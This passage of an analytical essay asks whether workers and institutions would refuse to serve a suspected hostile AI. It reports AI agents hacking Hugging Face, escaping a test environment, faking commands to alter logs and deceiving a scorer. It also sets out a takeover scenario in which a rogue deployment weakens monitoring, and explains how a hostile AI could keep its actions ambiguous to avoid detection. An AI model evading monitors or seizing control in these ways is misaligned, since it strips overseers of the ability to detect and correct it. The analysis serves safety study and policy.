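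This time Kaczyński and Tusk's foreign minister both insisted that the drone incursion was deliberate (RBC-Ukraine, 2025). Only 4 per cent of PiS voters thought it could have been a mistake, as did 17 per cent of voters for Tusk's party. After Smolensk, the claim that Russia had attacked with the help of Polish officials was an accusation against Tusk's government, so PiS gained by making it and Tusk's party gained by denying it. Neither party had anything to gain by defending Russia over the drones.

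Not everyone agreed. Aris (2025), in *One in three Poles blame Ukraine for the drone incursion*, cites a Res Futura Foundation study that found a third of Poles blamed Ukraine. But the foundation mainly analyses social media discussion, where a few people can post a great deal and some accounts may be fake, so the poll is probably the better guide. Poles had also watched Russia wage war on neighbouring Ukraine for more than three years, and few were inclined to give Russia the benefit of the doubt.

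People sometimes agree quickly on who was responsible, perhaps because the culprit admits the act, witnesses see it, people trust the investigators, or nobody influential gains by disputing the answer. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Case | Culprit admitted it | Witnesses saw it | Investigators trusted | Influential people gained from a dispute | Opinion settled quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
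| Pearl Harbor | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed | No | Yes, in the United States |
| Drones over Poland | No | Partly | Mostly | Few in Poland | Yes, in Poland |
| September 11 | Later | Yes | Less so abroad | Yes, abroad | No, not worldwide |
| MH17 | No | Partly | Not in Russia | Yes, in Russia | No, not in Russia |
| Smolensk | No admission | Hardly, because of fog | By one side | Yes, in Poland | No |

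Poles agreed about the drones without an admission, while opinion about September 11 remained unsettled even after one. Across the five cases, the factor that best matches public agreement is the absence of an influential group that gained from a dispute. But five cases prove little, particularly when they were picked because their outcomes differ, and once a dispute has happened it is easy to find somebody who gained from it.

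People can also agree quickly and be wrong. The Polish poll asked about Russia's aim, which is the hardest thing to establish about an attack, and respondents made up their minds in four days without seeing any Russian orders. If political leaders agreed at once that an AI system was hostile, the public might accept their judgment just as quickly and with as little evidence.

### How far loyalty explains the disagreement

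People's existing loyalties predict much of what they believed in these cases. Russians and the Dutch drew opposite conclusions about MH17, PiS voters and their opponents disagreed about Smolensk, and people's opinions of the United States correlated with who they thought was responsible for September 11. But loyalties predict these beliefs less well than the examples suggest.

In 2013, 40 per cent of voters for the Polish People's Party thought there might have been an attack at Smolensk, although their party was part of the accused government. In 2020, only 2 per cent of those who supported its leader for president thought so. Both groups were small and made up of different people, so the change may mean little, but the 2013 figure is evidence against the view that voters simply repeat their party's line. Religion didn't determine whom people blamed for September 11 either, since 64 per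 cent of Nigerian Muslims named al-Qaeda, not far below the 79 per cent of Nigerian Christians.

In 2016 a Russian state-run pollster found that 64 per cent of people aged 60 or over blamed the Ukrainian army for the MH17 crash, against 28 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 (The Moscow Times' *Half of Russians Blame Ukraine for MH17 Crash*). The young had not switched to blaming Russia, since only 1 per cent of all respondents did. They may have watched less state television or cared less about the subject. Loyalty may keep people from accusing their own side without making them believe its account, and many are left with no firm opinion.

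People without an opinion rarely stop a government from acting. European governments imposed sanctions on Russia, the United States went to war in Afghanistan, and Poland's governments opened and closed inquiries, all while their publics disagreed about who was responsible. A government needs the support of enough officials and voters to act, but it doesn't need its opponents to agree.

Mass refusal has to come from the people who work for the accused party. To punish Russia for MH17, European governments only had to persuade one another. But refusal could have deprived the Russian army of its missile launchers only if Russian soldiers had stopped operating them, and hardly anyone in the population they came from blamed Russia. Similarly, foreigners might believe that an AI was hostile, but only the workers in the data centre running it could walk out, and they would have heard the operator's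 version first.

Governments can act in the public's place. A state that considered an AI hostile could order its power company to disconnect the data centre, which would require a few obedient engineers rather than an entire workforce. That is a more realistic hope than mass refusal, but it only works if the data centre is in the state's own territory or in a friendly country.

### Who would defend an accused AI

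The comparison with these disasters is too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI system has no citizens and nobody grows up believing that loyalty to it is a duty. Russia had television channels, diplomats and tens of millions of patriotic citizens to defend it over MH17. An AI hostile to people in general would also struggle to find a large group that expected to gain from its success, unless it promised some people a reward.

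The developer of an accused AI system would be its most obvious defender, but an unreliable one, because a company can give up a model more easily than a country can give up its army. OpenAI could easily do without the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, though it would find it much harder to abandon a model that earned most of its revenue. Competitors would benefit from the accusation and might spread it whether or not it was true.

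Users might defend the AI too. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a companion or a trusted helper, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users had no reason to think the model was dangerous. If they had, some might have stopped using it at once, but others would have weighed a technical report about something it had done on a distant server against a year of finding it patient and kind.

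States would be the strongest defenders of an accused AI. A government that used the system to run its power grid or its army would have much to lose by admitting that it was hostile, and switching it off would be dangerous. If the developer came from the same country, a foreign accusation against the AI could easily become an accusation against the nation. Russia has never handed over the men convicted over the downing of MH17, and a government that depended on an accused AI might likewise refuse to let foreign investigators see the system's logs.

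An AI could also become a party issue without defending itself. Suppose that before the January blackout, the governing party had promoted the grid agent as a way to lower electricity bills. The opposition would gain by calling the blackout an attack by a machine the government had put in charge, while the government would gain by blaming a faulty sensor. Either might be right, but the line crews would know their own party's explanation before the engineers had finished reading the logs.

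Polls about MH17 or September 11 can't show how those crews would decide, because most respondents were far from the event, whereas the crews would see some of the evidence themselves. Being close to the grid might make them better informed than the public, but it would also give them a reason to hope the agent was innocent.

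## How sure people must be before they refuse

The line crews would have to decide whether to keep working before anyone could prove whether the grid agent was hostile. How sure they need to be depends on how much refusing would harm them and how likely it is to help.

### A simple threshold

Suppose a line worker who refuses to work gives up wages worth *w*. A hostile agent would do harm that the worker values at *h*, in the same units, and refusing would prevent that harm with probability *q*. If the worker thinks there is a probability *p* that the agent is hostile, the expected benefit of refusing is *p* × *q* × *h*. Refusing pays when that benefit is greater than *w*, which is the same as saying

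*p* > *w* / (*q* × *h*)

Let the unit be a month's wages, so that *w* is 1, and suppose the worker would give up 50 months' wages to prevent the harm. If refusing were certain to work, the worker should refuse once the chance of hostility passes 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. This is a low threshold, and in the earlier example of an agent that stayed on a company's servers, even investigators who allowed generously for a cheating agent's mistakes put the chance of hostility above it, at between 5 and 6 per cent.

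The bar rises quickly as refusing becomes less likely to help.

| Chance that refusing prevents the harm | How likely hostility must be before refusing pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 100% |
| 1% | 200%, which is impossible |

In the last row, the worker would stay at work even if the agent confessed.

After the investigators' report in the earlier example, the northern line crews thought there was a 69 per cent chance that the agent was hostile, and the southern crews 16 per cent. This disagreement affects whether they should refuse only if the chance that refusing works is between about 3 and 12.5 per cent. Above that range both groups should refuse, and below it neither should.

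Doubt about whether the AI is hostile may therefore matter less than doubt about whether refusing would help. The northern and southern estimates differ about fourfold, but the chance that one person's refusal stops an AI could range from close to certain for an engineer who controls the right switch to one in a million for a warehouse packer. That chance also depends on what other workers do, which creates a separate obstacle because they may all wait for someone else to refuse first. A hostile AI might gain more by making refusal look pointless than by disputing the evidence. It could let people know that it had copies in several countries, or that it had already found replacements for anyone who left.

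### What the formula leaves out

The results depend heavily on *h*, and 50 months' wages is a very low value to put on preventing a disaster that might kill the worker's family. If the worker valued preventing it at a million months' wages, and refusing had a 1 per cent chance of success, then a 0.01 per cent chance that the AI was hostile would be enough to justify refusing. Anyone who reasoned this way would have to refuse to work for almost every capable AI system, which hardly anyone does.

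A person's estimate of the danger may do little to determine whether they quit. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but he stayed. Someone whose job is to make the models safer may well think that leaving would increase the risk, and then even a very high estimate of the danger is not a reason to leave.

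Refusing can also hurt people other than the worker. If the line crews walk out in January, hospitals go without power. A worker who counts that harm as another nine months' wages has a *w* of 10, and would need to be 20 per cent sure even if the walkout were certain to stop the agent. If the walkout had only a 10 per cent chance of success, even complete certainty would not be enough.

Some people would refuse even if it didn't help, because they don't want to take part. Suppose a worker would give up five months' wages to avoid having helped a hostile AI. If refusing has a 1 per cent chance of preventing the harm, this worker should refuse once the probability that the AI is hostile reaches about 18 per cent. Under the simple formula, refusing wasn't worthwhile even for a worker who was certain. This motive may be fairly common, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments harshly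 blamed a person who followed an AI's criminal orders. Evidence about the AI's aim matters a great deal to such workers, because they would have no reason to be ashamed of working for a harmless AI.

### Whose belief counts

A few people and organisations could stop much of an AI's activity at once. A grid operator can disconnect a data centre, a cloud firm can suspend the account an AI runs on, a bank can freeze the money it uses to pay people, and a government can order any of them to act. *q* is high for them, so they can act on much weaker evidence than a packer can.

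They also have more to lose. Suppose that cutting off a suspicious customer would cost a cloud firm $20 million in lost business and legal claims, and would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the AI, which may have copies elsewhere. If a hostile AI would do $500 million of harm and the firm expected to pay for all of it, the firm should act once it was 8 per cent sure the AI was hostile. If it expected to pay for only $50 million, it would wait until it was 80 per cent sure. The law on who pays for damage could therefore have a large effect on how quickly a firm acts on its suspicions.

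Companies have withdrawn services on this scale before. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Within ten days Amazon had removed WikiLeaks from its servers, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything, but the companies were under pressure from American politicians. WikiLeaks later said that the payment companies' refusal had cut its revenue by 95 per cent, but its website was soon running on other companies' servers, and supporters made more than a thousand copies of the site. An AI that could move between servers would be just as hard to keep offline, though it might have trouble paying people. A small group of companies that can act this fast can also act against the wrong target.

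Relying on a few decision-makers also gives a hostile AI fewer people to deceive, bribe or threaten. And some workers who seem indispensable can be replaced. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept much of the traffic moving.

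The general public matters less directly. People elect governments and buy AI companies' products, and some would be offered the jobs of workers who walked out. If most people thought the line crews had panicked over a faulty sensor, the grid company would find replacements more easily.

### Stopping before anyone knew the cause

People have sometimes withdrawn from a danger long before they understood it. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had filled with cyanide. Within days, police were driving through neighbourhoods warning people over loudspeakers, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from over a third to less than a tenth. The police never identified the poisoner. They caught a man who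 had demanded $1 million to "stop the killing", but prosecutors charged him only with extortion.

Investigators found just a handful of poisoned bottles, so any one of the 31 million was very unlikely to be dangerous. People threw theirs away because doing so cost only a few dollars, another brand would work as well, and not taking the capsules was certain to protect them. They also knew exactly what to avoid, even though they didn't know who was responsible. Tylenol regained most of its customers within about a year, after the company introduced tamper-evident packaging, although the murders were still unsolved.

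The case of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner is less encouraging. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Investigators soon suspected a system that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. That December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated that without a fix the type might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It relied on a warning to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

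On 10 March 2019 a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, and European regulators followed the day after. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, when new satellite data showed that the two planes that crashed had moved in similar ways. All three acted before Ethiopian investigators published their first findings in April. The American grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing billions of dollars.

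A few dozen officials grounded the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet in three days, without asking pilots or passengers to refuse individual flights. But the FAA had known for months that the plane was dangerous and had forecast more crashes, and it acted only after a second one. Regulators could also reverse the grounding. Similarly, workers would need less evidence to suspend an AI system for a week and then restart it than to give up their jobs, so the threshold is lower where someone has arranged a safe way to pause.

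### Working on under a known danger

In the spring of 2020, American meat plants became centres of COVID-19 infection. Everyone who worked there knew the danger and could lower their own risk by staying at home. Some workers walked out and some plants closed for a while, but most workers carried on. They needed the money, and the state of Iowa warned that people who refused to return to work could lose their unemployment benefits. Congressional investigators later counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at five large meat companies in the pandemic's first year.

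This is discouraging for mass refusal because the meat workers had a better reason to refuse than most people working for an AI would have. Meat workers who stayed home protected themselves, whereas someone who stops working for a hostile AI loses their own wage and shares any benefit with everybody else.

The staff of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine kept working under a clearly hostile occupier. Russian troops shelled and captured the plant in March 2022. The Ukrainian operators stayed at the controls under armed guard because reactors and spent fuel need constant cooling, and an accident would have threatened their families in the town next door. They shut down the last working reactor that September, but the fuel still needed looking after. Thousands of employees left over the following two years. Others stayed but refused to sign contracts with the plant's new Russian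 operator. The operator barred them from the site in February 2024.

The staff at Zaporizhzhia had no significant doubts about any of the four attribution questions. They kept working because walking out would have been dangerous and because the soldiers had guns. An AI that ran a power grid or a water system could similarly keep people working, even without soldiers, if those who wanted to stop serving it also depended on what it controlled.

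### What officials and OpenAI did after July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face gave people an actual occasion to refuse. OpenAI could stop the agents most easily, and it did so once it had traced them, without deciding that they were hostile. On 28 July OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, stayed in use. Treating the two differently was partly justified because the prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

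OpenAI also paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's investigation had found that training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. That is a good reason to pause, regardless of what the agents wanted. By November, OpenAI had released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

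Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI had no obviously safer company to switch to. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

Officials mostly asked for information. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*), and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August. In September Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over internal communications and technical details. According to Kapko, Hawley complained that the outside investigators had seen too little of what led up to the attack and what followed it. He asked what would happen if agents hacked critical infrastructure, banks or utilities,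 and who would be liable.

Those organisations might one day have to cut off an AI, so it matters whether they get the evidence. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, came closer to addressing this when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its models' risks. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to the report it had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. He plans a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. ABC News adds that even narrow attempts by Congress to regulate technology have repeatedly collapsed.

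### What the public feared

By the autumn, most Americans were worried about AI. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 73 per cent said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, while 55 per cent said slowing development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing.

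Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report similar results from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which the Associated Press published in October. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

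The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have changed opinion much. The share of people who told Reuters that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but the rise could be chance, since the poll's margin of error was three points. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the attack.

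Investigators try to distinguish people using AI to harm humanity from AI agents acting by themselves, and the same poll asked which danger worried respondents more. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI, 33 per cent chose AI agents, and 12 per cent gave no opinion. The majority may still have taken the second danger seriously. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

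If an AI attacked a power grid today, more people would probably first suspect a human of directing it than suspect the AI of acting alone. They would often be right, but they would also look for someone to arrest before they thought of refusing to work for the AI.

Even the third who worried more about AI agents amount to nearly 90 million American adults, far more than would be needed to stop an AI if they included the right people. But worrying about AI in general is very different from believing that a particular system is hostile, and even more different from giving up a month's pay over it. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked what AI companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.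 Respondents could make these demands with very little effort or sacrifice, since other people would have to carry them out.

People who worry about AI also keep using it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an August survey in which half of Americans said they were worried about the technology, as did 48 per cent of those who used it every day. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was deeply concerned about what AI was doing to children, but she regularly uses it to create assignments and help with tests. Her concern is consistent with her use of AI, because giving it up would make her job harder and would not noticeably protect children.

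Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take jobs like his and mentioned *Terminator*, a film in which machines try to kill everyone. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told Ortutay and Sanders. In the formula his *q* is close to zero, and better evidence about an AI's goals would not raise it. Pollsters have often asked Americans how much they fear AI, but to find out whether Americans would refuse to work for it, they would also have to ask how many believe, as Theusch does, that they can do nothing to control it.

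## Whether repeated incidents and better records would settle the question

People such as Theusch might become more certain of the danger if AI systems kept causing serious incidents. Writers on AI risk use the term *warning shot* for an incident that alerts the public before a catastrophe. A series of warning shots would help workers recognise a hostile AI only if the AI revealed its hostility early and people drew the right conclusion.

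### Why a hostile AI might act too early

One argument for expecting a warning shot is named after Leeroy Jenkins, a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his team is still planning an attack, he charges in alone, and the whole team's characters die. If many AI systems were secretly hostile, each would have to judge when it was strong enough to win, which is extremely hard. The most overconfident one would act first and probably fail, and people would then examine the others much more closely.

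The first attempt would tend to be premature, because the AI with the lowest estimate of the time it needs would act first. If a hundred hostile AIs each need eight years to prepare, and their estimates vary around eight years with a standard deviation of two years, the lowest estimate would typically be about three years. With only three such AIs, it would typically be a little over six years, so the first attacker would be much closer to ready. Waiting longer is also risky for an AI, because its developer may replace it in the meantime.

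Copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, so they shouldn't count as separate estimates. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a single prototype. A patient AI could also hold back until it was almost certain of winning. But the argument holds if even one system is impatient, and developers keep releasing models of very uneven quality.

Some versions of the argument count accidents as warning shots. For example, a military drone that mistook civilians for soldiers could turn the public against AI without being hostile. Counting accidents makes warning shots more likely but less useful to workers, who would learn that AI can kill people but not whether any system was working against them.

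### Why people might ignore the warning

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any single event will make people recognize the danger of AI. In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, they argue that people get used to a threat while it is still weak. Science fiction long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a turning point. Then chatbots that had learned to imitate people made the claim when there was still little reason to believe it, and AI companies discouraged their models from repeating it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is happening with deception and escape, which early models have already attempted in small, unimpressive ways. They want governments to act on ordinary warnings because an unmistakable one may never come.

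People can also dismiss a warning because they predicted it. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes specialists who found the Hugging Face attack unsurprising and therefore acceptable. It compares them to people who say that dragons will of course burn down the town if nobody chains them properly, but keep breeding them.

### Nine months of incidents

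The incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 are a fair test of both arguments. The first was an espionage campaign by a Chinese group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes human operators who told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in, and Claude did most of the rest. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Only a handful of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded.

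Many security specialists were unimpressed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why Claude did what the attackers wanted 90 per cent of the time when it gave everyone else so much trouble. Critics quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that would let others check its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models and had its own interest in the matter. The doubts about what AI could do look weak after July 2026, but the complaint about missing evidence was valid.

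The political response was small. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a newsletter post from early August, describes a congressional hearing that also had to cover quantum and cloud computing.

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, one or more people used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Two published accounts disagree on how many people did it, though both rely on the security company Gambit. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) attributes the thefts to a small group, while VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026) describes a single attacker. Gambit held back its full report until 10 April to give the victims time to respond.

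The attackers also got into a Mexican water utility. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the security company Dragos found that Claude identified the systems that run the utility's physical equipment and planned a way into them, although the attackers had shown no earlier interest in those systems. People had ordered the intrusion but apparently not that part of it, so the answer to the control question differs between steps of the same attack.

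In April Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document, and few people noticed it.

On 1 July the security company Sysdig described an attacker it named JadePuffer. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig's claim to have found the "first documented case of agentic ransomware", meaning that an AI agent had carried out a whole extortion attack on a company's database. According to Breached.company (2026), the agent mishandled the encryption key and the attack earned no ransom. The same source lists a TechCrunch headline with the objection that the attack "still needed a human". Another security company titled its response *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

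Three weeks later OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins by its models (its later assessment covers four). Meta disclosed another case on 6 August. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already published 44 cases in May in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had tried to hide what they did.

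This time politicians reacted within weeks. Besides the letters and investigations, several members of Congress proposed emergency powers over AI. In September Senator John Kennedy tried and failed to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A few days later Sanders unveiled the bill he had been planning, which would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

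The Lemoine effect fits these events well until July but badly afterwards. If earlier alarms had worn people out, the Hugging Face attack should have received less attention than GTG-1002. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that people noticed it partly because the AI companies themselves told everyone it mattered, whereas JadePuffer was hardly covered outside specialist security sites. The Hugging Face attack was also more serious, since OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. If the companies' authority did make the difference, that is a problem for the refusal argument, because a developer will be least willing to use its authority when its own model looks hostile.

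The evidence supports the Leeroy Jenkins argument somewhat better, because AI systems acted recklessly and people found out. But people were behind GTG-1002 and the Mexican breaches, and probably behind JadePuffer. Most of the break-ins that the developers disclosed were by agents working on tests. None of these cases involved a hostile AI that had clearly moved too soon, so the public learned more from them about AI's capabilities than about its goals.

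### When more incidents stop helping

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that some AI system now in use is hostile, and that each new incident is three times as likely if such a system exists as if none does (a likelihood ratio of 3). The odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent incident triples the first number. After five incidents the odds are 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71 per cent.

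But most people have another explanation in mind. Suppose the same person also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI companies are merely careless or self-promoting, and expects this to produce exactly the same reports. That leaves an 89 per cent chance that neither explanation is true. Each incident triples the weight of both explanations. After five incidents, the weights are 243 for hostility, 2,430 for carelessness or self-promotion, and 89 for neither.

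| Incidents so far | Belief in hostility, no rival explanation | Belief in hostility, with the rival | Belief in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 48% |
| 3 | 21% | 7% | 70% |
| 5 | 71% | 9% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 9% | 91% |

If someone starts out thinking the rival explanation is ten times as likely as hostility, and no incident changes that ratio, their belief in hostility levels off near 9 per cent however many incidents follow. Each report still changes what they believe, but mostly about the companies.

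The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, reads the Hugging Face attack much like this. He blames OpenAI for running dangerous experiments to do well on hacking benchmarks, and thinks the agents' alarming written reasoning may only echo science fiction. He first described the "swarm" as programs handing out subtasks to helpers, but later added a correction because METR's report described hundreds of independent agents. He left his conclusions as they were, and the correction gave him little reason to change them, since careless experiments could produce a large swarm as well as a small one.

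Evidence that is more likely under hostility than under carelessness would be far more useful. Suppose that after the fifth incident investigators find a log that is ten times as likely if an AI is hostile as under either other explanation. The weights become 2,430, 2,430 and 89, and belief in hostility rises from 9 to 49 per cent, which no number of further incidents like the earlier ones could do.

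The 71 per cent figure also assumes that the incidents are independent, but the real ones were not. Anthropic found its cases because it went looking after OpenAI's admission, so the run of disclosures in late July and August partly reflects how hard companies were searching. Even someone sure that a hostile AI existed somewhere would not know whether it was the one in their own data centre.

### Whether a hostile AI could stay ambiguous

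A hostile AI that understood this would try to make everything it did look like cheating, error or somebody's orders. OpenAI's agents didn't try to do this, but later ones might. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the attack may therefore be the last warning shot. She told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that later agents will probably be more attentive to people, for example because companies may train them on human judgements of their work.

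Cotra describes how a hostile group of agents could gain power without attacking an outsider. They would first set up a *rogue deployment*, a set of copies running on the AI company's computers without permission. They would then weaken the monitoring that might find them and draw newer models into the group. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group would come to control the training of later models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models. In August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are much more speculative, since each requires the company to keep missing what is happening.

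The main objection is that taking power requires many steps, and any of them could expose the AI. If it needs 50 risky steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of revealing its hostility beyond doubt, its chance of completing them all unexposed is 8 per cent. If the chance of exposure at each step is 0.5 per cent, its chance of completing them all rises to 78 per cent.

Large acts are riskier at each step because they involve more accomplices, leave traces in more organisations' records and bring in more investigators. Lee's robot factory would be hard to pass off as ordinary business. In Cotra's scenario, the AI avoids most of these acts because it only has to control the chips and data centres that the company is already buying and building, with permits and for a profit.

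To stay ambiguous, the AI would still have to work slowly, turn down useful opportunities that it couldn't explain away, and risk being replaced before it finished. It probably couldn't seize a country's power stations or army while leaving people in real doubt about its aim. But it might not need to take them until it had so much control inside the company that it was too late for people to refuse to work for it.

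Developers may also make their systems more ambiguous by accident. Cotra pointed out to Patel that a company that shelves a misbehaving model will try a slightly different training method. The new model may still have the problem but not show it. If the company repeats this often enough, the models it keeps will be the ones its monitors can't catch.

### Logs, identifiers and outside investigators

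Saved logs are the most likely source of evidence that could distinguish hostility from carelessness, provided the AI can't tamper with them. In the transcripts Cotra studied, no agent managed to rewrite a log afterwards. The altered transcripts came from agents that pretended to run one command while running another in the background.

A company can protect its logs against later changes by immediately copying each entry to storage that the agents can't reach. It can also give an outsider a *hash* of the entry, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the original. Neither measure would expose a fake command, because the log would simply preserve the fake. Investigators would need a second record of what the computer actually did, such as its network traffic, to compare with the log.

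An *agent identifier* is a code attached to an agent's messages that shows which model it runs on and whose account it uses, like a car's number plate. Some commercial agents already sign their requests to websites this way. If identifiers were compulsory on sites such as RentAHuman, people could at least see who had hired them and would know which jobs to refuse. An agent trying to hide would leave its identifier off or steal someone else's. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face. A stolen identifier would point investigators to an innocent company. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but a downloaded model can pretend to be a person.

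Outsiders also need access to the evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident, read the complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. All this could take weeks or months, so METR also proposes quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts.

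The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. One reader argued in a comment that the report by Wijk and colleagues could not be called independent, because OpenAI had the power to remove material. Cotra told Patel that METR has no formal authority over companies and works under contracts with those that choose to let it in. She also regretted that researchers could not experiment on the prototype. Patel thought an ordinary government inspection would probably have been useless, because even a slightly less skilled team would have missed what happened.

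Other dangerous industries don't leave the study of incidents to the company involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where formal systems collect data on near misses as well as accidents. Investigators can then study a single case closely or look for patterns across many. Airliners carry flight recorders on every flight, and investigators independent of the airline read them after an accident.

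### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

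OpenAI's agents injured nobody, but they did try to deceive a scorer. The test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether California's SB 53 required a report. The public would not see a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

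The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and asks companies to keep the documentation for at least five years. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as safety components in electricity grids. Once those rules apply, these systems will have to record events automatically, and companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months.

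The grid company might still not have to report the hypothetical blackout. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and the company could argue that a nine-hour outage was reversible. It would have to report the blackout if it had caused a death or serious property damage.

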